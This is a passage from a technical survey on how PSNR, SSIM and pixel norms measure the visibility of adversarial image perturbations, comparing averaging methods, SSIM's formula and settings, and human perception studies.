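Papers sometimes treat 30 dB as the threshold of good quality. Chang and Echizen (2025), who hide watermarks in photographs, write in *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* that satisfactory PSNR values are typically between 30 and 50 dB. *New version of Gram-Schmidt Process with inverse for Signal and Image Processing* gives the same range, but as the typical PSNR of lossy compression, which discards detail to make files smaller.

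*Comparison of Fractal and Wavelet Image Compression* explains that compression researchers trade file size against distortion, which they usually measure in PSNR. A typical PSNR range describes where their methods tend to end up on that trade-off. When the range passed from compression to watermarking, it came to be treated as a standard of quality, which is a different claim.

The bands were rough even within video coding. A post on an industry mailing list, *Common ways to evaluate encoded video quality?*, rated 10 to 20 dB as poor, 30 to 40 as acceptable and 50 to 60 as very good, at least for broadcasting. It recommended PSNR partly because a range in decibels is easy to remember, which probably helps explain why the range became so widely used outside video coding.

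There are good reasons not to apply the 30 to 50 dB range to adversarial perturbations. Every perturbation within 8/255 has a PSNR above 30 dB, so reporting "over 30 dB" for that budget adds no evidence. The human tests in *Hide and Seek* also suggest that a budget of 8 levels over the whole image is too strong to go unnoticed. The upper end of the range is very strict. In a saved 8-bit file, 50 dB allows at most 65% of the values to change, and that many only if each changes by one level.

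Liu, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation* that researchers built the usual quality measures for distortions such as the blur and blocking that compression causes, and that adversarial perturbations often look quite different. They add that the standard rating scale concentrates on visible noise, so measures tuned to it are not sensitive enough near the threshold of visibility.

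Even for compression, PSNR is valid in fewer cases than the rule of thumb implies. Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari (2008), in *Scope of validity of PSNR in image/video quality assessment*, found it a valid measure of video quality as long as the content and the type of codec (the compression method) stay the same, but its correlation with human ratings drops sharply when the content changes. Korhonen and You, in *Peak signal-to-noise ratio revisited*, attribute much of this weakness to a systematic shift that depends on the content. For example, if noise at 32 dB on foliage bothers people as little as noise at 37 dB on a plain wall, PSNR could order the noise levels correctly within each picture and still do badly when the two pictures are pooled. Korhonen and You find that when content and distortion type are fixed, PSNR may perform about as well as more complex measures, and sometimes better.

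For adversarial images, this supports using PSNR to compare different strengths of one attack on the same picture. It gives much less support for using PSNR to compare fine-grained noise with a pasted square, or for applying one fixed threshold to all pictures.

### Averaging decibels

Papers usually report one PSNR for a whole set of images. They can either compute PSNR for each image and average the decibels, or average the squared errors over all the images and convert that average to decibels once.

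Averaging PSNR in decibels across images favors attacks that spread their error unevenly. Suppose one attack leaves an MSE of 1 on one image and 127 on another, while a second attack leaves an MSE of 64 on both. Both attacks have a mean MSE of 64, which converts to 30.07 dB. The second attack's average PSNR is also 30.07 dB, but the first attack's PSNRs are 48.13 and 27.09 dB, which average 37.61 dB, about 7.5 dB higher.

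Averaging PSNR values in decibels gives the same result as converting the geometric mean of the errors (the n-th root of the product of n errors) to PSNR. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and equals it only when every image has the same error. The average PSNR is therefore never lower than the PSNR of the mean error, and when it is higher, it makes an attack's perturbations look smaller. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the gap between the two PSNR figures approaches 2.5 dB for a large set.

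The effect reverses a ranking in *Hide and Seek*. SmoothFool, an attack that filters its perturbation to keep it smooth, has a higher mean squared error than the fast gradient sign method, yet its mean PSNR is 4 dB better. Converting the mean errors directly shows what happened:

| Attack | Mean MSE | Mean of the PSNRs | PSNR of the mean MSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 3.686 | 44.32 dB | 42.47 dB | 1.85 dB |
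| DeepFool | 24.55 | 40.98 dB | 34.23 dB | 6.75 dB |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.07 | 32.75 dB | 32.68 dB | 0.07 dB |
| Fast gradient sign method | 59.20 | 30.42 dB | 30.41 dB | 0.01 dB |
| SmoothFool | 65.26 | 34.40 dB | 29.98 dB | 4.42 dB |

SmoothFool drops from third place to last. The fast gradient sign method hardly moves because it changes almost every value by the full budget, so its errors are nearly equal across images. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, and some images need much larger changes than others. SmoothFool's gap means that its errors must also be very uneven. Their geometric mean is about 24, little more than a third of the ordinary mean. Images that it barely changed have very high PSNRs, which offset the low PSNRs of the badly altered ones.

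In the same paper, Liu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.92 between MSE and PSNR. For single images, the coefficient is exactly −1, because PSNR falls whenever MSE rises. Averaging again accounts for the whole difference, since ranking their 23 attack settings by mean MSE and then by mean PSNR reproduces the −0.92.

Both methods are in current use. *AudioLift* states that it averages the decibel values of individual frames. Kiefhaber, Niklaus and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for software that generates missing video frames, described in *Benchmarking Video Frame Interpolation*. They acknowledge that averaging decibels is the most common practice in their field, but they average the squared errors before converting to decibels because they often score only parts of an image. If a test covers 1% of one image and 99% of another, averaging the two PSNRs gives the small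 part as much weight as the large one.

For adversarial images, whether to average the PSNRs or the errors depends on the claim. The mean of the PSNRs is closer to what happens to a typical image, while the mean error responds strongly to the worst ones. The worst images matter if an author claims that people will notice none of the perturbations, and a low percentile of the individual PSNRs would show them more directly than either average. If the attack leaves even one image unchanged, that image's PSNR is infinite, which makes the mean of the PSNRs infinite too. The author then has to drop or cap that value, and should say so.

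### A pair that people rank the other way

PSNR can rank two altered images in the opposite order from human observers, and careful averaging cannot correct this. Liu, Zhou and colleagues show two altered versions of one photograph, taken from a large collection that human observers rated for stealthiness. The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.04 (about 10 levels), produced the first, which has a PSNR of 28.35 dB and a mean opinion score of 0.33, where higher scores mean a less noticeable change. GUAP, an attack that uses a generative network, produced the second in a mode that distorts the image spatially. The second has a lower PSNR, 27.36 dB, but a higher opinion score, 0.58.

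The GUAP image has about 26% more squared error, but the observers still found it closer to the original. This is probably because a slight spatial distortion changes many values near edges and leaves smooth areas clean, whereas the fast gradient sign method adds grain everywhere. A PSNR advantage of 1 dB is therefore not enough to call one kind of attack stealthier than another. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate their point, so it doesn't establish how often PSNR gives the wrong order.

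## SSIM

SSIM compares two images in small overlapping windows, so its value depends on where a change falls and what the picture looks like there. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed it because equal squared errors can look very different. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB), and got these scores:

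| Change to the photograph | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Shifted brightness | 0.990 |
| Stretched contrast | 0.917 |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 0.775 |
| Blur | 0.705 |
| JPEG compression | 0.695 |

"Image Quality Assessment: From Error Visibility to Structural Similarity", which introduced SSIM, distinguishes the quality of an image from the visibility of its changes. The paper argues that an image with stretched contrast deserves a high score, even though the change is easy to see, because a simple brightness adjustment would recover nearly all of the original, whereas blur and heavy compression destroy detail for good. This makes sense for judging compression, and SSIM tracked people's ratings of 344 compressed images better than PSNR did. It is a drawback for adversarial images, because SSIM gives high scores to some visible changes by design.

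### The formula

The calculation starts with an 11 by 11 pixel window at the same place in both images. Let μx and μy be the mean pixel values in the clean and perturbed windows. The standard deviations σx and σy measure contrast, and the covariance σxy is positive when the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places. These statistics all give more weight to pixels near the centre, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so the central 5 by 5 pixels get about 83% of the weight.

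Three terms compare the windows:

brightness: l = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure: s = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

Each term is 1 for identical windows. The structure term can fall almost to −1 when one window looks like the photographic negative of the other.

The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat. Wang and colleagues set C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible pixel values, and C₃ = C₂/2. For pixel values from 0 to 255, this gives 6.50, 58.52 and 29.26. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary but report that their results hardly depended on it.

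With C₃ at half of C₂, the product of the three terms simplifies to

SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / ((μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂))

The window then moves along by one pixel, and the image's score is the plain average over all positions.

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, use a rearrangement that makes the behaviour of SSIM much easier to predict. If σδ² is the variance of the perturbation inside the window, then

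SSIM = [1 − (μx − μy)² / (μx² + μy² + C₁)] × [1 − σδ² / (σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The two numerators, (μx − μy)² and σδ², add up to the mean squared change in the window. SSIM therefore uses the same squared error as PSNR, but splits it into the shift in the window's mean and the variation around that shift, and divides each part by a different quantity. The divisor for the shift is usually far larger because it contains the squared brightness of the picture.

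### The example perturbations at equal PSNR

Perturbations A and C both have a PSNR of 30.07 dB. A's random changes of 8 levels roughly cancel in the window's mean and add a variance of about 64. In a flat window, σx is 0, so the SSIM score is 58.52 / (58.52 + 64), or 0.48. In a strongly textured window, with a clean standard deviation of 40 levels, the score is (2 × 1,600 + 58.52) / (2 × 1,600 + 58.52 + 64), or 0.98.

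C moves the mean by 8 levels and adds no variance. Where the original mean is 128, SSIM is 1 − 64 / (128² + 136² + 6.50), or 0.998.

| Perturbation | Clean window | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flat | 1 | 0.478 | 1 | 0.48 |
| A | standard deviation 10 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.822 | 0.80 |
| A | standard deviation 40 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.98 |
| C | mean 128 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
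| C | mean 20 | 0.946 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

A and B always have the same L2 norm, L-infinity norm and PSNR, but their SSIM can differ. If B's signs look random within each window, B scores about the same as A. If the attack shifts all the pixels in a neighbourhood in the same direction, B resembles C there and scores higher than A.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much SSIM can vary at a fixed squared error. They added noise to a small picture, which lowered its SSIM to 0.30, and then searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM at the same error. The best image scored 0.93 and kept the local patterns of the original. The worst scored −0.54 and had light and dark reversed in some places.

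SSIM and PSNR seem to be nearly equivalent when one distortion grows stronger on one picture, but not across different pictures. A has an SSIM of 0.48 on flat paint and 0.98 on gravel, with no change in PSNR. Some researchers still think the two measures are nearly the same. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a mathematical critique, cites work by Dosselmann and Yang, who removed the constants from SSIM and found that it explained 93% to 100% of the variation in a matching local squared error. It also cites Horé and Ziou, who showed that PSNR is close to a linear function of SSIM for SSIM scores between 0.2 and 0.8, as long as brightness stays similar.

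### Texture and visual masking

The higher score on texture has a basis in human vision, because busy backgrounds hide faint patterns, an effect called contrast masking. Wang and colleagues note that, consistent with masking, their contrast term responds less to a given change when the original contrast is high. They also describe their brightness term as consistent with Weber's law, which holds that the smallest visible change in brightness is roughly proportional to the background brightness.

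*Understanding SSIM* objects that both effects describe a stimulus against its background within one picture, whereas SSIM compares two pictures. This objection is weaker for adversarial perturbations than for most distortions, because the perturbation is added to the clean picture, as the faint pattern in a masking experiment is added to its background.

A bigger problem is that SSIM describes the background only by its variance. According to Wang and colleagues, masking depends on whether the two patterns are close in position, fineness and orientation. A single sharp edge has high variance too, but it hides much less than gravel does. In a window with half its weight on a wall of level 50 and half on a sky of level 150, the standard deviation is 50, so A scores 0.99, although both surfaces are flat and the grain would show on each. *Understanding SSIM* reports this effect in a rendered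 scene with a trash can, where noise is equally strong on both sides of an edge but the scores are very high in a wide band around it.

### A pale square that barely moves the average

Perturbation D, the pale patch of 10 by 10 pixels, is easy to notice, but it affects few of the windows that SSIM scores. The original program by Wang and colleagues scores only windows that fit entirely inside the image, so a 224 by 224 picture has 214 × 214, or 45,796, of them. At most 20 × 20, or 400, overlap the patch, and the rest score exactly 1.

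Even if all 400 windows scored −1, the average over the whole image would be 1 − 2 × 400/45,796, or 0.983. If they averaged 0, the overall average would be 0.991. D therefore always scores at least 0.98, while A scores less than that unless the picture has strong texture nearly everywhere.

The map of window scores does show the square. At the square's centre, the brightness term alone keeps the score below about 0.55. Wang and colleagues present these maps next to the averages and say that an application could weight some regions more than others. Anyone who tests patches should report the lowest window score along with the mean.

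The share of SSIM windows that a small altered region affects depends heavily on image size. A 10 by 10 square can overlap 83% of the windows in a 32 by 32 image (400 of 484), but only 0.04% of those in a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

### Moved, turned and swapped pictures

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested SSIM on pairs of images chosen to expose its weaknesses. In one pair, a small shift or rotation of a horse image made a classifier label it a truck. The two images look nearly identical to people, but their SSIM is only 0.36.

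In the other two pairs, the content changed. One showed two different animals, and in the other the researchers swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. They also added noise to the original pictures for comparison.

| Original picture | Different animal or face | Same picture with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Face | 0.95 | 0.87 |

SSIM is higher for the face swap, which shows a different person, than for a noisy image of the same person. As with D, the face swap probably scores well because windows away from the face hardly change. Noise, by contrast, lowers the score almost everywhere.

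Small movements score badly because the structure term compares pixels at fixed positions. In an extreme case, moving a checkerboard of single black and white pixels sideways by one pixel swaps the two colours everywhere, and the score drops from 1 to −0.996. *Understanding SSIM* points out that from a normal distance the two boards can be impossible to tell apart. A checkerboard and a plain mid-grey square can also look identical from that distance, but they score 0.004.

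These few pairs were chosen because SSIM fails on them, so they don't show how often it fails on ordinary attacks. They do show that a high score doesn't prove the content is unchanged, and that a low score doesn't prove people will see a difference.

### Dark areas and colours

Much of the criticism in *Understanding SSIM* concerns the brightness term. Raising pure black by 2 levels gives a score of 6.50 / (4 + 6.50), or 0.62, though most people could not see the change. Raising it by 26 levels gives about 0.01, and larger increases, all the way to white, score between that and 0. By contrast, lowering white from 255 to 200 still gives 0.97. In photographs with evenly spread noise, the lowest scores therefore tend to be in the dark regions, where, according to the paper, the noise is hardest to see.

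For a grainy attack like A, the effect on the score is usually small because the grain barely changes the mean of a window. The effect matters more for attacks that change the brightness or colour of whole areas, such as smooth shadows or colour casts.

SSIM also handles colour poorly. The formula takes a single value per pixel, so researchers must either convert the image to greyscale or score each channel separately. Converting to greyscale hides some visible changes. *Understanding SSIM* reduces the red, green or blue component of solid colours until the score falls to about 0.99. A score that high usually indicates indistinguishable images, but the differences are obvious. The paper advises against using SSIM on colour images at all.

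Scoring the channels separately can produce the opposite error. Suppose an attack randomly raises or lowers the red of each pixel in a flat area by 16 levels, and moves the green by 8 levels the other way. Perceived brightness stays almost constant, because green has about twice the weight of red in the usual brightness formula. The grey version scores almost 1. The separate channels score 0.19 for red, 0.48 for green and 1 for the untouched blue, an average of 0.55. Neither result shows whether a person would see the coloured speckle.

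Some attacks are designed around human colour vision. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present one in *Anti-I2V*, which protects photographs from being animated into fake videos. Their method converts a picture to L\*a\*b\*, a format that separates lightness from colour, and perturbs only the two colour channels, then also changes the picture's coarse patterns. Its SSIM is 0.80, the lowest of the six methods they compare. They explain that people notice colour changes less, while SSIM and PSNR register the differences in red, green and blue.

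The explanation is plausible but covers only part of the method, because changes to coarse patterns can also alter brightness. The method ranks third of six on LPIPS, a learned measure of image difference, which gives the explanation a little support. The comparison uses only computed measures, so it doesn't show whether people notice the changes less.

### Settings that change the score

Two researchers can apply "SSIM" to the same pair of files and get very different results. Here is perturbation A in a flat area under several settings:

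| Setting | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Each colour channel separately | 0.48 |
| Brightness only | 0.67 |
| Brightness only, after halving width and height | 0.89 |
| Values from 0 to 1, with L left at 255 | 1.00 |
| Values from 0 to 255, with L set to 1 | 0.00 |

The score rises from 0.48 to 0.67 because, as with PSNR, A's random changes partly cancel in the brightness average. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels cancels more of them. Both steps are legitimate, since Wang and colleagues used the brightness channel at half size in their test against human ratings, to match how people view images at a comfortable distance. But the same grain can score 0.89 with their procedure and 0.48 with separate channels.

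The last two rows are mistakes. L has to match the range of the values, or the constants swamp the image or practically disappear.

Images with values from −1 to 1 need to be shifted to a range that starts at 0 before computing SSIM. The formula assumes that values are never negative, and on the −1 to 1 scale mid-grey is close to 0, where the brightness term is most sensitive. Even with L correctly set to 2, the SSIM of perturbation C at mid-grey drops from 0.998 to 0.19 without the shift.

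The SSIM score also depends on window size. An earlier version of the index used unweighted 8 by 8 squares, which left visible blocks in the map of scores, and Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted window to remove them. Hameed and György write the formula with the mean and standard deviation of the entire image, which treats the image as one window. If the standard deviation of the whole image is 60, A then scores 0.99, even if half the image is flat sky.

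Resolution can change the sign of SSIM's structure term. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth ramp from dark to light with its mirror image. The structure term is 0.86 at 256 by 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 by 64 and −0.90 at 16 by 16, although the images look alike at every size. At 256 by 256, each window covers such a small part of the ramp that the constant C₃ outweighs the negative covariance between the two images.

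Some variants of SSIM raise the three terms to different powers. If the structure term is negative in a window and its power is not a whole number, the result is undefined, and many programs return an error value. Authors who use such a variant should say how they handle those windows.

### Scores reported for common budgets

Few attack papers describe all of these settings, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated images, using 24,000 pictures cropped to 256 by 256 pixels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured SSIM for their attack on the confidence of vision-language models.

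| L-infinity budget | Attack | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.85 |
| 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.892 |
| 16/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.63 |
| 16/255 | Vu and colleagues | 0.80 |
| 16/255 | Five rival methods tested by Vu and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| 32/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.47 |

The gap between 0.85 and 0.892 at 8/255 may have little to do with the attacks. Random changes of 8 levels would score 0.85 on texture with a standard deviation of about 12 levels and 0.892 on texture with about 15, so slightly more textured photographs could account for the whole difference. Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed SSIM for each colour channel, and their means for twelve combinations of model and question set range only from 0.881 to 0.902. The lowest score for a single image was 0.666.

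The SSIM gap at 16/255 is too large to dismiss easily. The PSNRs Vu and colleagues report correspond to typical changes of only 5 to 7 levels, far below the 16 their budget allows. Eddoubi and colleagues took ten steps of almost 8 levels each, which probably left many pixel values near the limit. If so, the perturbations differ greatly in size despite having the same L-infinity budget, and the SSIM gap correctly reflects that difference.

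Eddoubi and colleagues, working at 8/255, say that a better score supports a claim of lower measured distortion, not of invisibility, and they do not call their perturbations imperceptible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, also working at 8/255, describe theirs as small but perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images. They also scored two harmless edits. Light JPEG compression got 0.967, and cropping two pixels and resizing got 0.696, well below the attack's score.

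### SSIM as the attacker's limit

An attacker can also limit a perturbation with SSIM instead of a norm. Hameed and György search for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label while keeping SSIM above a chosen minimum. Because SSIM is awkward to optimize directly, they set a separate minimum for each of the two bracketed factors in their rearranged formula. The search then alternates between improving the attack and raising the penalty for any factor that falls below its minimum.

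The first target was a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist L-infinity changes. A standard L-infinity attack, with the same budget as in training, succeeded on 7% of the test images. The SSIM attack succeeded on almost all of them, and on more than 80% when an SSIM of at least 0.8 was required. Only the L-infinity attack had to stay within the training budget, so the comparison shows how narrow the classifier's defence was more than which search method is better.

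A comparison with the elastic net attack, which keeps the L1 and L2 norms small without a fixed budget, is fairer. The researchers used its result for one digit 3 as the starting point for an SSIM search. The two final images had almost identical norms:

| Attack on the digit 3 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 10.95 | 2.69 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SSIM search started from it | 10.88 | 2.67 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

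The elastic net image is nearly unrecognizable, while the other is still easy to read as a 3. SSIM is more informative than the norms in this case.

On CIFAR-10, the SSIM attack fooled all three robust classifiers on every image when success required no minimum SSIM score. Against the strongest classifier, it succeeded about 10% more often than the elastic net attack when the minimum was 0.8 and about 20% more often when it was 0.9. Choosing the successful step with the highest SSIM, instead of the last step, also raised an ordinary attack's success rate by about 6 to 11% at a minimum of 0.8.

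Hameed and György also used SSIM to filter out images the attacks had altered too much. With an L-infinity budget of 20/255, some attacks with low SSIM scores made aeroplanes and deer look like frogs, dogs and birds. A classifier that labels an image a frog when it now looks like one is arguably correct, so counting it as fooled overstates the attack's success. They judged by eye that the original class was still recognizable at an SSIM of about 0.7 or higher.

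That is a much lower standard than invisibility. They could see the changes even in images that scored 0.95 or more after a search designed to keep SSIM high. They inspected small images themselves and did not run a viewing experiment, but a single visible example is enough to show that an SSIM of 0.95 does not guarantee an invisible change.

*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) uses similar separate limits for brightness and structure, and estimates how much each one restricts the attack. In its example, a small loosening of the structure limit helped the attack about 145 times as much as an equal loosening of the brightness limit, so the method can hold brightness fixed without weakening the attack much. This suggests that, at least in that example, an attacker gains little from the high scores SSIM gives to uniform brightening, because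 the attack needs patterned changes, which are easier to hide in texture.

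## What people see: experiments that test the measures

Since 2018, researchers have tested these measures by asking people to name what an altered picture shows, to say when a change becomes visible, or to rate how bad it looks. The results disagree mainly about SSIM. The largest collection of ratings, from 2025, supports PSNR and the L2 norm more strongly than most earlier papers did, at least when people compare images altered by noise-like attacks with the clean originals. For attacks that recolour or redraw a picture, none of the measures in these studies matched human judgment well.

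### When a small norm is not enough

A limit on a norm is necessary for an altered image to look like the original if every altered image that people take for the original falls within it. A defender who relies on a limit that isn't necessary fails to cover some unnoticeable attacks. The limit is sufficient if every image within it looks like the original. If it isn't sufficient, the defender may train a network to keep the old label for a picture that now shows something else.

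Sharif and colleagues argued that limits on the usual norms are neither necessary nor sufficient for images to look alike. They showed that a small norm is not necessary by slightly shifting or rotating thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels. The results look like the originals but differ from them by at least 15.83 in L2 norm and 0.87 in L-infinity norm, far above any normal limit.

To test sufficiency, the researchers asked 399 people to label small images by choosing among ten categories. One group saw clean images, and a second saw versions that fooled a network but were not meant to mislead people. A third group saw versions that the researchers had built to mislead people as well. Nobody saw more than one version, so nobody could recognize an altered picture from its clean copy. The table gives the share of correct labels:

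| Size of the change | Clean | Built to fool a network | Built to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5% of pixels (handwritten digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 norm of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity norm of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member made the last column of the first row by redrawing parts of the digits in a photo editor. People mostly read the results as different digits, and were confident in their answers.

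One objection is that the L2 and L-infinity budgets are large. On a 32 by 32 colour image, an L2 norm of 6 means a typical change of about 28 levels per value and a PSNR of 19.3 dB. This norm is 12 times the budget of 0.5 that RobustBench later adopted. An L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25 levels, roughly three times the usual budget of 8. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted upper limit for L2 in the literature, so they chose 6.

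They concede that lower limits might be sufficient to keep the two images looking alike. Any norm limit is sufficient if it is low enough, since at zero the images are identical, but a lower limit may also exclude attacks that would have fooled the network without anyone noticing. The study therefore doesn't establish that an attack within 8/255 can change what people see in a picture.

A narrower finding holds despite this objection. At a fixed norm, people recognized pictures with a higher SSIM more easily. The second and third groups saw images with the same L2 norm, but the second group labelled 89% correctly and the third 57%. The researchers had started the attack from a high-SSIM image for the second group and from a low-SSIM image for the third. In the L-infinity test, they raised or lowered SSIM after every step. This is good evidence for SSIM, but only on a coarse task, because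 people can often name the animal in a visibly damaged thumbnail.

### Equally visible changes with different norms

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured visibility directly. Participants started from a clean photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. They could return to the original at any time. The researchers tested eight simple patterns of change and two adversarial ones. They also included four trials with a sudden, obvious change and excluded anyone who responded too early or too late in any of them, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

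If a norm captures visibility, all the just-noticeable versions of a picture must have the same norm. Each simple pattern changes s values by a levels each, so its p-norm is

(s × aᵖ)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

Two patterns that change the same number of values, s, therefore have the same p-norm only if they change each value by the same amount, a. The researchers compared two patterns on the cat picture, each changing 288 red values. Participants noticed the change at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered across the picture, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. The norms at these two thresholds differ for every p, so the result is evidence against every p-norm as a measure of visibility, including L2 and L-infinity. If visibility did follow a p-norm, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 experiments.

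The panda picture gave a similar result. Participants noticed a change to the red values of 288 scattered pixels at 57.5 levels. They noticed a change to all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values in total, at 31 levels.

The adversarial patterns were visible at much smaller norms than a smooth change. On the macaw, participants noticed the projected gradient descent pattern at a median L2 norm of 4.1. They noticed a pattern that moves every value towards mid-grey by the same amount only at a median of 17.3. These norms correspond to PSNRs of 42.0 and 29.5 dB, so two equally visible changes to the same picture differed by more than 12 dB.

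SSIM failed the same kind of test. On the panda, the just-noticeable images for the fast gradient sign method and for the mid-grey pattern had clearly different SSIM scores.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) quantified the mismatch in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, the published version of the study. For each measure, they divided the largest median distance at which a pattern became noticeable by the smallest, a ratio that would be 1 for a perfect measure.

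| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity norm | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Distance inside a network | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The very large ratios come partly from two extreme patterns that change a single colour value in the picture. About half the participants never noticed those changes, even at 128 levels, and this table leaves out their answers. These patterns make SSIM look especially bad because Sen and colleagues averaged it over windows of 7 by 7 pixels. One changed pixel affects only 49 of about 86,000 windows, so the average hardly moves. The ratio for SSIM therefore exaggerates how badly it does on ordinary attacks.

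The 3-norm fits best overall, although L-infinity does better on the panda. This is probably because visibility depends only weakly on how many values change. On the panda, people noticed the scattered three-colour change to 288 values at 31 levels and the change to all 268,203 values at 9.5 levels. The second pattern changes 931 times as many values, and people noticed it at about a third of the strength. The L2 norm predicts that they would notice it at about a thirtieth of the strength, the 3-norm at about a tenth, and L-infinity at the same strength. The observed result falls between the 3-norm and L-infinity predictions.

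The last row of the table gives the straight-line distance between the two images' representations in the final hidden layer of Inception v3, an image classifier. For the macaw image, the median distance was 1.8 when the red dots were just noticeable and 13.6 when the projected gradient descent perturbation was just noticeable. The attack moved the representation more than seven times as far at the same visibility because it was designed to change that network's response. This is a good reason not to treat distance inside a network as a measure of what people see.

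Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has clear limits. It used only three pictures, and in practice a person inspecting an image usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. But a single solid counterexample is enough to refute the claim that one norm works for all pictures, and they found several.

### What people notice at a given L-infinity budget

The same experiment shows that no single L-infinity budget marks the limit of visibility. In the cat picture, people did not notice a changed rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels until the change reached 35 levels, but Inception v3 already labelled the cat a lynx at 20. A defender who considers only changes up to the usual 8 levels would miss this attack. In the panda picture, people noticed the changes made by the fast gradient sign method at 4 levels, half the usual budget.

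Recent studies of protective and adversarial perturbations give mixed results at these budgets. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared clean and perturbed face photographs side by side and did no better than chance at 4/255. This seems to conflict with the panda result, but the two studies used different attacks, pictures and displays. Sen and colleagues' participants saw the picture change in place when they pressed a key, which can make small differences easier to spot than a side-by-side comparison does.

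*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks on vision-language models, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten participants each looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from a second attack and about 30% from each of the other two. The paper calls AnyAttack the most easily detected, but these are not ordinary detection rates. All 40 images were perturbed, although the participants believed that only half were, and because they had to pick 20, the four figures had to average about 50%. The results still show that some attacks are much more conspicuous than others at the same budget.

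In a separate test with equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, participants flagged 42% of one attack's images as suspicious when the perturbation budget was 16/255 and 27.4% when it was 8/255.

### Ratings with the clean image alongside

Threshold experiments test whether a measure stays constant when visibility does. Rating studies test something easier, which is whether a measure puts images in roughly the same order as people do. The table gives the size of the rank correlation with human judgment in three studies where people saw both images:

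| Measure | Fezza and colleagues (2019) | *Hide and Seek* (2022) | Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.82 | 0.885 |
| L2 norm | 0.958 | 0.80 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.77 | 0.827 |
| L-infinity norm | 0.645 | 0.68 | 0.657 |

The first column comes from *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). They applied six attacks at five strengths to twelve photographs, and 18 people rated the resulting 360 images on a five-step scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The paper concludes that norms are unsuitable for judging adversarial images and that image quality measures should replace them. Its results support rejecting L-infinity but not L2. Among the 18 measures tested, L2 and PSNR tied for second in rank correlation with the ratings, behind Most Apparent Distortion (0.973)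 and ahead of SSIM.

All the correlations in that study except the one for L-infinity probably overstate how well the measures work, because Fezza and colleagues deliberately included everything from invisible changes to ruined pictures. One of their budgets was 3, which exceeds the full brightness range on either common scale and so imposes no limit. Almost any measure that grows with the size of a change can distinguish a faint perturbation from heavy noise, but distinguishing two faint perturbations is harder and matters more to an attacker.

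*Hide and Seek* used a simpler question, asking computer science students whether the two images in a pair were identical. For each of 23 attack settings, the researchers compared the share of "different" answers with the setting's average score on each measure. Each correlation is therefore calculated from 23 points, too few for the difference between correlations of 0.82 and 0.77 to mean much.

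The researchers first tried to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In 200 trial questionnaires, workers called image pairs different about half the time, whether the two images were identical or showed completely different things. Any perception study that recruits online without strict attention checks could have the same problem.

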